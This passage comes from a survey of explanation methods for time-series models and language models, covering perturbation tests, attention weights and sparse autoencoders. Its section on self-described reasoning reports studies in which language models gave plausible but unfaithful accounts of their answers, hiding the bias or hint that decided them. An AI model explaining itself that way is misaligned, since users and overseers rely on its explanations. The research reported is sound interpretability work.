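| Pattern in the map | Cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regions of positive and negative influence | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals across the whole input | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals over the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
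| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Last time step only | 24 | 0.96 |
| Almost entirely positive or entirely negative | 8 | 0.97 |

Diagonals in the maps usually indicate a seasonal pattern. On monthly rainfall, the best forecaster linked each future month to the same month in earlier data, while a poor one mostly relied on the latest reading, so the maps can help diagnose a bad forecaster. The averages are less informative because they mix datasets of very different difficulty, and a strongly seasonal dataset is likely to produce both diagonals and low errors.

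For multivariate series, PAX-TS changes each channel in turn and records the effect on every forecast channel. On data from an electricity transformer, one channel influenced two others more strongly than their own past did. PAX-TS never changes two channels together, so it cannot measure an interaction like the one between V1 and V6. It therefore addresses dependencies between channels only in part, although Peter and colleagues credit it with addressing them.

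Forecasts can also be explained in terms of trend and season, which can tell a developer more than a list of influential dates. Kechris and colleagues did this for TimesFM, a large pretrained forecaster, on one series with a known trend and seasonal cycle. The error grew from 0.2 one step ahead to 2.14 much further ahead, mainly because the model underestimated the trend by 21%. Its seasonal part was off by only 5%.

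Some forecasting systems combine so many models that no single explainer suits all of them. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, trained a tree ensemble to imitate such a system on 70 series of daily shop sales, then explained the imitation with SHAP. They added an artificial feature with a known effect, and the SHAP values had a correlation of 0.961 with that effect. This is encouraging, but the correlation would be the same if all the SHAP values were twice as large as they should be.

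Zhao and Ma also found that the surrogate imitated the system less well on irregular series, which were harder to forecast, so the explanations are least reliable where users may most want them. Differences in scale between series also make SHAP values less informative. If departments sell 1,000 items a day on average, the SHAP values for a department that sells 10 must add up to about −990, so they mostly reflect the department's small size. Zhao and Ma avoid this by rescaling each series separately.

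### Explaining an anomaly

An anomaly detector may use an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct normal data. A large reconstruction error then signals an anomaly, so explaining the anomaly means explaining the error. The simplest explanation lists each channel's error, but the channel with the largest error may not be the faulty one. If the network reconstructs a machine's temperature partly from its power consumption, a faulty power meter may cause a large error in temperature. SHAP can instead attribute the total error to the inputs that produced it.

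Such explanations are hard to test on linked channels because the usual datasets contain few suitable cases. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) examined eight benchmarks and found that, in six, at least half of the labelled anomalies were visible in individual channels for 89% to 100% of their duration. It concludes that none of the labelled anomalies requires a detector that models several channels together. Most benchmarks also leave out what their channels measure, so nobody can judge whether an explanation linking two channels makes sense.

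### Economic series

Economic data combine many of these difficulties. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) reviews methods for explaining forecasts of quantities such as inflation and growth. It collects advice and examples from other studies but includes no comparison of its own.

Their main concern is non-stationarity, meaning that the behaviour of a series changes over time. Market volatility may help predict losses during a crisis but be noise in calm years, so a single global score for it describes neither period. García-García and colleagues suggest tracking the SHAP values over time instead. If the score for oil prices suddenly rises from near zero, they take this as a sign that the economy has entered a new regime.

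A jump in the score is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish a new regime. If a linear model gives the oil price a weight of 2 and the average price is 50, the score rises from 0 at a price of 50 to 60 at a price of 80. The model has not changed, and the relationship between oil and the economy may not have changed either.

Lags also cause problems for SHAP, because an economic model often receives the last 12 monthly values of each variable and SHAP would score each value separately. With five variables, there are 60 features, and the influence of one variable, such as interest rates, is spread over 12 small scores. Vector SHAP treats each variable's history as one feature, which reduces the number of feature sets from 2⁶⁰ to 32. Like ShaTS's single score per sensor, its single score per variable doesn't show which time steps mattered.

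García-García and colleagues also warn that explanations can be unstable. LIME's explanations may differ drastically from one month to the next, even if the model is stable, because LIME changes the inputs at random and can create economic conditions that could never occur. They recommend resampling the data in blocks of consecutive observations, which preserves short-term dependence, and computing a range for each SHAP value. If the range for retail sales includes zero, for example, an analyst should not draw conclusions about consumers from that value.

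Economic figures are also released late and at different times. Industrial production may have a high importance score in a forecast made with complete data and none in one made before its release. An explanation of an early forecast therefore has to use only the data available on that day, or it will attribute the forecast to information the model did not have.

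## Testing explanations of time series

Real datasets do not record why a trained model gave an output, so researchers usually test explanations indirectly, by altering the measurements that an explanation marks as important and recording how much worse the model performs. Samek and colleagues introduced this perturbation test for images, and it is now also the standard way to compare explainers for time series.

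### Altering the important points

The test begins with an explainer's scores for one series. The tester replaces the highest-scoring point with another value, runs the model again, replaces the next point, and so on. If the explanation is faithful, the probability of the predicted class should fall quickly. The tester then repeats the process from the lowest-scoring point upwards, which should make little difference at first. The degradation score is the average gap between the two runs:

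DS = (1/m) × Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is the probability after replacing the i most important points, Lᵢ is the probability after replacing the i least important ones, and m is the number of points replaced. The score lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9, and the tester tries two replacement values with the same explanation:

| Replacement | Order | After 1 point | After 2 points | Degradation score |
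|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reading | Most important first | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| | Least important first | 0.9 | 0.8 | |
| Extreme reading | Most important first | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Least important first | 0.1 | 0 | |

The extreme reading causes the steeper drop wherever the tester puts it, so the drop is no evidence for the explanation. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) reports this effect in early experiments, where a few replacements took the probability from 1 to 0 regardless of which points were changed. The altered series no longer resembled anything in the training data. Many earlier tests replaced only the most important points, so they could not have detected this.

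No milder replacement is neutral for every dataset, a problem already described for explainers. Correlated points cause a different problem. Suppose a model raises an alarm if either of two neighbouring readings is above a limit, and both are. An explanation that credits only one reading gives a sufficient reason for the alarm. But the explanation seems to fail when that reading is replaced, because the other still triggers the alarm.

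The same explanation would pass a test that keeps only the important points and replaces the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both tests among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Another is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in output. Integrated Gradients satisfies it by construction.

### A first test on real series

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) made the first such comparison on a range of real time series in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*. They tested five explainers on ten datasets, nine from the UCR archive and one of heartbeats. The models were a small convolutional network, a recurrent network and, where available, a larger ResNet-type network from the literature.

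They altered the points whose scores exceeded a threshold, such as the top 10%, in four ways. Two changed single points, either to zero or to the "inverse", which is the series' maximum minus the original value. The other two changed a short stretch starting at an important point, by reversing it or replacing it with its average. As a control, they repeated everything with randomly chosen points. These are the average losses of accuracy for the small convolutional network, where a larger loss should indicate a better explanation:

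| Explainer | Zero | Inverse | Reversed stretch | Averaged stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Saliency maps (plain gradients) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random points | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The "inverse" column is nearly worthless as a test, because inverting random points lowered accuracy as much as inverting the points chosen by the best explainers. Averaging a stretch of the series was a much better test. Averaging random stretches lowered accuracy only a little, so the large drops for DeepLIFT and relevance propagation probably do reflect their choice of points.

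The ranking also depended on the network. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, scored 0.00 in all four tests on the recurrent network. LIME did worse than random points in all four tests on the ResNet-type networks, which Schlegel and colleagues attributed to the large number of features. They concluded that SHAP was the most robust choice across networks, but called the experiments preliminary. The results are averages over ten datasets, so they can't show whether the ranking held on each one.

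### Synthetic series with known answers

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, avoided unnatural inputs by generating the data themselves, so they could replace a removed value with a fresh draw from the same process. They combined ten arrangements of informative values with seven kinds of background signal, giving 70 datasets. Each series had 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most datasets, they raised the informative values by 1 in one class and lowered them by 1 in the other.

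One study compared ten explainers and a random control on four networks (two recurrent, one convolutional and one transformer). It reports results only for models with an accuracy above 95%, so the explainers' failures can't be attributed to poor models. The explainers generally found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every channel at those steps. On one of the recurrent networks, removing the values that the explainers scored highest did not clearly reduce accuracy more than removing random values.

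The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of explainer. When a convolutional network processed the same data as an image, its maps picked out the right channels. Ismail and colleagues do not recommend treating time series as images, because this can make the model less accurate. Their remedy, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, raised the combined precision and recall score of plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another, still far below a perfect score of 1.

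They also found that a steep drop in accuracy did not indicate a correct explanation. In most cases, the explainers that caused the steepest drops had the lowest precision and recall.

This finding counts against perturbation tests only if the known answers are right, but those answers describe the data rather than the model. If a dataset has 100 informative values and a model uses only ten of them, a perfect explanation of the model has a recall of 10%. Šimić and colleagues make this objection to the benchmark. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not need every informative feature.

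Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared the two kinds of test directly. They hid one pattern in each noisy series of 150 points: a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend. Each pattern had two datasets, one where the classes differed only in the pattern's height and one where they differed only in its length, which made eight datasets in total. They scored three explainers on two networks, once by whether the explainer found the pattern and once by the degradation score.

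The explainers located the higher or longer pattern better in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for the other class in six. For example, occlusion on one network scored 0.681 for locating a strong wave and 0.308 for locating a weak one. With zeros as replacements, its degradation scores were 0.231 for the strong wave and 0.561 for the weak one. Across datasets and classes, the average correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

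Neither score is clearly right. Baer and colleagues note that a model may detect a level shift from its edges alone, in which case a faithful explanation would leave out most of the pattern. But the result means that a degradation score can't be used as evidence that an explainer has found the pattern that separates the classes.

### Choosing a replacement value

The classes may differ partly because the replacement value looks like one of them. If a model has learned that a flat line at zero means "normal", replacing points with zeros can never make a normal series look abnormal. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found differences between classes on real data too, especially with the replacements that seemed most effective overall. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*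 (2023), which they cite, tried 16 replacement rules. On most datasets, no rule changed the predicted label of more than about 60% of the series.

Baer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the average degradation score. For two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their scores. An explainer that scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other has an average of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5, so its adjusted score is 0. The penalty reveals uneven results between classes, but not whether the explainer or the replacement value caused them.

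Another option is to change the model. According to Šimić and colleagues, Turbé and colleagues added noise to the training data so that noisy replacements would resemble what the network was trained on. This is sensible for comparing explainers in a laboratory, but it doesn't help a hospital check a model it already uses, because retraining would produce a different model.

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* measures the loss of accuracy in a committee of independent "referee" classifiers. This makes the result less dependent on one model's quirks, but it means the test can show only that a stretch of a series contains information about the class, not that the original model used it.

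Šimić and colleagues ran the largest comparison of replacement rules, testing 23 rules and 12 attribution methods, one of them a random control, on five types of network and five datasets. They used five trained copies of each network, two sizes of altered region and both orders of replacement, which made 27,600 runs for each test series. They scored each attribution method by how widely and consistently it separated important from unimportant points.

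No replacement rule or explainer was best everywhere. Replacing points with zero, the series' average or the output of a Laplace filter, which responds to sharp changes, worked reasonably well overall. Smoothing did about as badly as inserting unrealistically large values, probably because a smoothed series keeps its main shape.

Results for one network trained on FordA, a standard dataset of engine-noise recordings, show how far apart explainers can be:

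| Explainer | Score with the best replacement rule |
|---|---|
| Feature ablation (similar to occlusion) | 0.451 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.311 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.222 |
| Random scores | 0.009 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.000 |

Kernel SHAP did worse than random here, although SHAP had looked like the safest choice in 2019. Šimić and colleagues ran it with a software library's default settings, which may draw too few samples for a series of 500 points, so the poor result may be due more to the settings than to the method.

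They recommend combining several replacement rules and giving more weight to the rules under which at least one explainer scores well. This reduces the influence of rules that break the model. But it could also favour a rule that happens to suit one explainer, such as replacing points with zero when the explainer does the same.

Recent papers have partly adopted this advice. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* uses a classifier that describes each stretch of a series by the shares of several concepts, which should add up to 1. The paper tests its explanations by replacing these shares with zeros, equal shares or average shares. It includes the last two because setting all the shares to zero is unnatural too.

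*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) also uses three replacement rules. When the replacements were based on neighbouring values, the paper's method did best on four of five clinical models. On the fifth, it scored 0.016, compared with 0.071 for Temporal Saliency Rescaling.

Results for forecasting are equally mixed. In *NVExplain* (2026), TimeSHAP passed a perturbation test 99.1% of the time on electricity transformer data but only 44.4% of the time on flu data, where Integrated Gradients reached 76.1%. *Time to Focus* (2022) had already found that no single explainer stood out in every respect. Someone choosing an explainer should therefore test several on their own model and data instead of relying on a published ranking.

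### When explainers disagree

Explainers often produce different explanations of the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) measured it on electrocardiograms. Using 873,710 recordings, each reduced to one representative heartbeat, they trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses. They then applied 12 attribution methods to all 90 networks.

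Closely related methods agreed well, with a correlation of 0.96 between GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. Correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low, but this alone doesn't show that any method is wrong, because the families measure different things.

Inconsistent results from a single method are harder to excuse. When Arends and colleagues retrained a network with different random starting weights, most methods' maps had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65 with the earlier ones. The maps could all be faithful, since the networks may have learned to use different parts of the heartbeat. But a researcher looking for a new sign of disease would be unwise to rely on the map from a single network.

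Further tests gave mixed results for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input. It was the most consistent method across retrained networks, with a correlation of 0.82, and it also did best in a perturbation test. Altering the 30% of the signal that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced the area under the ROC curve to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while using Grad-CAM's ranking left it at 0.92. But SmoothGrad did not fully pass the random-weights test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on images, because its maps still partly resembled the originals after the weights were randomized.

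The perturbation test may also have favoured SmoothGrad. Arends and colleagues replaced points with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little random noise, and SmoothGrad highlights points where the output is sensitive to small changes.

VXAI, a 2025 framework by Dembinsky and colleagues for evaluating explainable AI, sorts measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. It classifies them by the type of explanation, the context the test needs and the quality it measures. This helps researchers avoid running several versions of the same test, but it can't determine which explainer to use when two qualities conflict, as they do for SmoothGrad.

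### Evidence from users

An explanation can pass every computational test and still be useless to the person who receives it. Theissler and colleagues found in 2022 that few papers on explaining time-series classifiers included a user study, and none of the papers on subsequence methods did. Most papers showed a few examples chosen by their authors.

One exception was LEFTIST, the explainer that scores segments of a series. The 194 participants in its study found the explanations helpful. TSXplain, which describes a series in words, also did well in a user study.

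Hsu and colleagues showed two doctors the explanations from a classifier with built-in attention. On electrocardiograms, the doctors said the highlighted parts had no medical meaning because they did not cover whole intervals of the heartbeat. On a second dataset, they judged about half of the explanations correct. Two doctors are too few for a general conclusion, but they raised a specific and useful objection, that highlights should match the units experts use. This objection does not show that the explanations were unfaithful, since the network may have relied on those fragments.

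In a 2024 study by Riek and colleagues, clinicians rated heatmaps for detecting heart attacks in electrocardiograms. Arends and colleagues report that the average rating was 0.66 on a scale from −3 to 3, which means the clinicians found the maps only slightly helpful.

More recent studies have focused on counterfactuals. The 2025 human study of GenFacts used time series of gestures and handwriting. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which common measures did not match users' preferences, followed by interviews with 43 people. It concerns changes people could make to get a different decision, so its findings may not apply to heartbeats or machine vibrations. But they are a reason not to assume that people want the closest or sparsest counterfactual.

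Cost is a weak excuse for leaving users out of tests when the explanations are meant for the general public. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) recruited 167 people online, who each rated 12 counterfactuals on data that included German credit records. They took a median of 15 minutes and received £2.75 each, about £460 in total. Many explanations of time series are meant for cardiologists or maintenance engineers, who are much harder to recruit.

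### Software frameworks and their measures

Theissler and colleagues also asked for common software. Peter and colleagues reviewed what was available by searching GitHub, the main site for open-source code, in December 2025. The search returned 750 entries. They removed duplicates and little-used projects, then kept only installable, documented packages that support time series and offer several explainers or measures. Six remained:

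| Framework | Explanation methods | Made for time series | Evaluation metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSInterpret | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| tsCaptum | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Quantus | 26 | 0 | 36 |
| time_interpret | 18 | 9 | 17 |
| XTSC-Bench | 16 | 6 | 11 |

The frameworks overlap because several reuse code from one another or from general libraries. Together they contain 51 different methods, of which 25 use gradients, 16 alter the input, four produce counterfactuals and six work in other ways. Only 16 of the 51 were made for time series. The others may still work on time series, but often nobody has checked whether they do.

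The shortage is worse for evaluation. Of the 52 metrics, 44 can run on time series and six work only on images. Only two, Mask Information and Mask Entropy, were made for time series, and both are in time_interpret. They compare an explanation with a known answer, which these frameworks provide only for synthetic datasets, so none of the frameworks has a metric made for time series that works on ordinary recordings.

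Schlegel and colleagues published such metrics in 2019, using tests that reverse or average stretches of a series, but none of the six frameworks includes them. The frameworks also have no metric made for explanations by frequency. The usual perturbation tests are a poor substitute, because a small change to one frequency can alter the whole signal. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a newer Python package, generates synthetic series with known answers. This makes it easier to test explanations against those answers, but the frameworks still lack these metrics for real data.

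Theissler and colleagues' request has therefore been partly met. An earlier survey by Le and colleagues found only one framework that supported time series in 2022, so the number of tools has clearly grown. But a user who wants a wide choice of both time-series explainers and suitable metrics still has to combine several packages.

### Two versions of Integrated Gradients

Combining frameworks is risky if the same method gives different results in each. Peter and colleagues tested whether this happens with five methods that more than one framework offers. They trained a convolutional network to tell electrocardiograms with right bundle branch block from healthy ones, which it did with 96.98% accuracy. Saliency maps, occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution gave identical explanations across frameworks once the settings matched.

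Integrated Gradients did not. Peter and colleagues ran it in TSInterpret, which uses the Captum library, and in SIGN-XAI-2, which uses Zennit. Both versions had a baseline of zero and 50 steps between the baseline and the input. Over 443 test recordings, the mean rank correlation between their scores was −0.14, and none of the recordings had a correlation above 0.5. (The number of recordings is puzzling, because a 10% test set from the 3,316 records would contain about 332.)

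The two versions agreed more on the most important points. The overlap between their top 5% of scores, measured as the number of shared points divided by the number in at least one set, averaged 0.26. Roughly 40% of the points in one set were therefore also in the other, compared with about 5% for two random sets. Rank correlation counts every measurement equally, including the many that hardly matter, so it probably overstates the disagreement. Even so, a doctor comparing the two heatmaps would see substantially different explanations.

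Peter and colleagues do not identify a cause. The frameworks might explain different outputs of the network, treat the sign of the scores differently or contain a mistake. It would be useful to check completeness first, which should hold closely with enough steps. A version that fails this check is not computing Integrated Gradients for that output.

The experiment also doesn't show which version is right. In the one recording that Peter and colleagues illustrate, only the Zennit version highlighted the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists associate with the condition. That makes its explanation more medically plausible, but the network may have relied on something else. The experiment also covered only one method on one network and one dataset, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

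Peter and colleagues could compare only one metric across frameworks, and its values were consistent. But Le and colleagues had previously found substantial differences between implementations of other metrics. Peter and colleagues advise particular care when comparing published explanations without knowing which framework produced them.

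## Recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models

Most of the explainers compared so far treat a model as a function from a whole series to an output. A sequence model also computes intermediate results at every position, which an explainer can use. How much they reveal depends on how the architecture carries information from one position to the next.

### How each architecture carries information

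A recurrent network reads one step at a time and updates a hidden state:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The hidden state hₜ is a list of numbers that summarises the sequence up to step t. Because g is a learned non-linear function, there is no unique way to divide hₜ into a share for each earlier input. A bidirectional network also reads the sequence backwards, so each of its states can reflect the whole sequence.

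A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position and lets the positions exchange information through attention:

αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × vⱼ

The query qᵢ, key kⱼ and value vⱼ are learned transformations of the vectors at positions i and j, and d is the length of a key. The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1. An explainer therefore has a weight for every pair of positions, but each attention head produces its own set. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, has 16 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 512 weights for each pair.

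A state-space model also carries a state forward, but updates it linearly:

hₜ = Aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ × xₜ and yₜ = Cₜ × hₜ

In the original version A, B and C are the same at every step. Mamba, a widely used version from 2023, computes them from the current input, so it can choose what to keep and what to forget. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this recurrence and obtained a weight for every pair of positions:

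αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ × (Aⱼ₊₁ × … × Aᵢ) × Bⱼ, so that yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × xⱼ

For example, let A = ½ and B = C = 1, with the inputs 4, 0 and 2. The state goes from 4 to 2 to 3. The final output of 3 is the sum of 1 from the first input, 0 from the second and 2 from the third.

This division is exact, but in Mamba it can hide an input's influence. Suppose the model clears its memory whenever an input is negative. The second input, 0, scores zero even though it determines whether the first input, 4, stays in memory. If the second input were −1, the weights above would give an output of 2.5, but the actual output would be 1.5 because the model would also have cleared the 4 from its memory.

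The general surveys of 2018 to 2021 offered little for recurrent networks and nothing for Mamba, which did not exist yet. Guidotti et al. had no separate category for recurrent networks. Gilpin et al., Barredo Arrieta et al., and Rojat et al. pointed to built-in attention as a source of explanations, so much of their advice on sequences depends on whether attention weights explain anything.

### The dispute over attention

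Attention weights look like attributions and need no extra computation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights behave like attributions. They reasoned that the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights should change the output. Their main models were bidirectional recurrent networks with attention, trained to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

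Attention agreed only weakly with gradients. Their rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was about 0.37 on film reviews and 0.08 to 0.13 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. Attention's correlations with the effect of leaving out each word were similarly low.

Changing the attention weights often made little difference to the prediction. For one negative film review, the network put most of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. In some cases, such as medical records of patients with diabetes, a few words are decisive, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

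A small example shows how a recurrent network can make its attention weights irrelevant. Suppose a classifier reads "a great film" and adds up its summaries of the three words, weighted by attention:

| How the network reads | Summaries of the three words | Output with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Output with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 0, 5, 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Each word with its context | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

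In the last row, the network has already spread the meaning of "great" to the other two positions, so it doesn't matter which of them gets the attention. Jain and Wallace suspected something like this, and their results with a simpler model support it. When the model processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) propose adding a word-level training objective and report that it makes attention in recurrent classifiers more credible as an explanation.

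In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention together with all its other parameters, so they argued that a fair comparison would require another trained network. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

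They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. On two news datasets, making all the attention weights equal hardly reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Results on these datasets cannot settle the dispute, because attention weights are unlikely to explain much about a model that does not need them.

For the other tasks they trained an adversary, a network rewarded for making the same predictions as the original with different attention:

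loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

The adversaries succeeded, and predicted about as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple network that reads every word without its context, and measured how well it could classify the texts:

| Task | Recurrent network, learned attention | Recurrent network, equal attention | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
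|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful guides on every task, while the adversary's weights were much worse on all but anaemia, so learned attention is not arbitrary. But the test shows only that the highlighted words help to predict the label. A word can be informative for the simple network without having influenced the recurrent one, so the result supports attention as a plausible explanation more than as a faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on which of these a user wants, and that the adversaries are a concern for anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

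Later evidence suggests that how well attention explains a model depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that attention agrees with other importance measures when the model's predictions depend on it, but not when it acts only as a gate. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter's method produced adversaries for classification but not for question answering or inference. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that attention still predicts importance, though noisily, and that gradients often predict it better.

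### Attention in transformers

Transformers raise the further problem of how to combine hundreds of heads. Averaging them works for some language models and fails badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how far to trust each head:

score of a source = Σ over all heads of θ × (attention from that head to the source)

A source can be a word or a sentence in the model's input. To find the coefficients θ, they removed random sets of sources and recorded how much less likely the model was to generate the same answer. The head with the highest coefficient tended to attend to relevant words. For example, when a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, this kind of head attended to the distances in the match report, while others attended to unrelated words.

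Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new answer then takes less time than a single run. The scores predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that need dozens of runs for every answer. This is good evidence that attention contains usable information, but it doesn't show that raw attention maps are reliable explanations, because the method works only after Cohen-Wang and colleagues have calibrated the attention heads against the measured effects of removing text.

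Increasing attention to a word also need not increase its influence. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made small language models attend 16–24% more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they thought might help the models retain context. Predictions did not improve for two models, possibly got worse for a third, and improved in some cases and worsened in others for a fourth. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances, and some of the null results were at longer ones.

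### How surveys of language models redraw the classes

Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, sort explanation methods for language models by the type of transformer:

- Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a text in both directions. Their explanations include attributions, attention maps and probes, which are small classifiers that test what a model's internal vectors contain.
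- Decoder-only models, such as GPT-4, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Here the survey adds step-by-step reasoning and analyses of how examples in the prompt affect the answer.
- Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, read one text and write another, so an explainer can also examine the attention between the two parts.

This arrangement has the same drawback as earlier schemes based on model type. The survey lists LIME under encoder-only models because its example of LIME explains BERT, although LIME would also work on the other two kinds. Attention can also be displayed for all three kinds.

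The survey still distinguishes local from global explanations. Of the 24 methods in its main table, 16 are local, seven are global and one is both. The table has no ante-hoc category and instead divides the methods into 20 post-hoc ones and four "prompt-time" ones, where the model produces the explanation while it answers. An earlier survey by Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025), also titled *Towards Transparent AI*, adds a column for whether a method needs access to the model's internals. Ten of its 24 methods do not, so this column largely replaces the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods.

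Even these closely related surveys sometimes label the same method differently. ACDC, which finds the parts of a network responsible for a task, is classified as local in the earlier survey and global in the later one.

Long outputs also make it less clear what a "local" explanation covers. A classifier has one output to explain, but a language model's answer may run to several paragraphs, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A user has to say whether the explanation should cover a token, a sentence or the entire answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain each sentence separately by removing part of the input and measuring how likely the model is to write the same sentence again.

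### Models that describe their own reasoning

A language model can also explain its answers in words. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, because the model generates text in order. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the answer may depend on that text. In either case, the text may leave out the real reasons for the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased language models towards wrong answers, for example by making option A correct in every worked example in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The models often wrote a plausible argument for the wrong option and hardly ever mentioned the bias. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and examined the cases where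 the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse, but the experiments show that a model's convincing explanation can leave out what decided its answer.

Attribution can test part of such an account. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied their method to a reasoning model, scoring how much its final answer depended on each part of its written reasoning. A step with almost no effect was probably not needed for the answer, but a large effect is harder to interpret. If a biased model writes an argument for option A and then picks A, removing the argument may well change the answer, even though the argument omits the bias that led the model to write it.

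Palikhe and colleagues warn that this gap between plausible and faithful explanations is wider for language models than for older models. This seems right, because a fluent explanation is more persuasive than a noisy heatmap and no easier to check.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, requires a mechanistic explanation to describe internal variables and the causal pathways between them, predict what the model does on new examples, and be testable by intervening in the network. Saliency maps, attention maps and written reasons can provide clues, but they do not meet this standard on their own.

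The main obstacle is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. Two neurons, for example, can represent three features if each feature has its own combination of activations:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only one feature is active at a time, the two neurons together are enough to identify it, but neuron 1 alone is not, because a value of −0.5 could mean French or code.

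A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It approximates a list of activations h by a sum of learned directions dᵢ, most of them switched off for any one input:

h ≈ Σ aᵢ × dᵢ, with only a few aᵢ different from zero

Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction, guess what it represents, and change its strength to see whether the output changes as expected.

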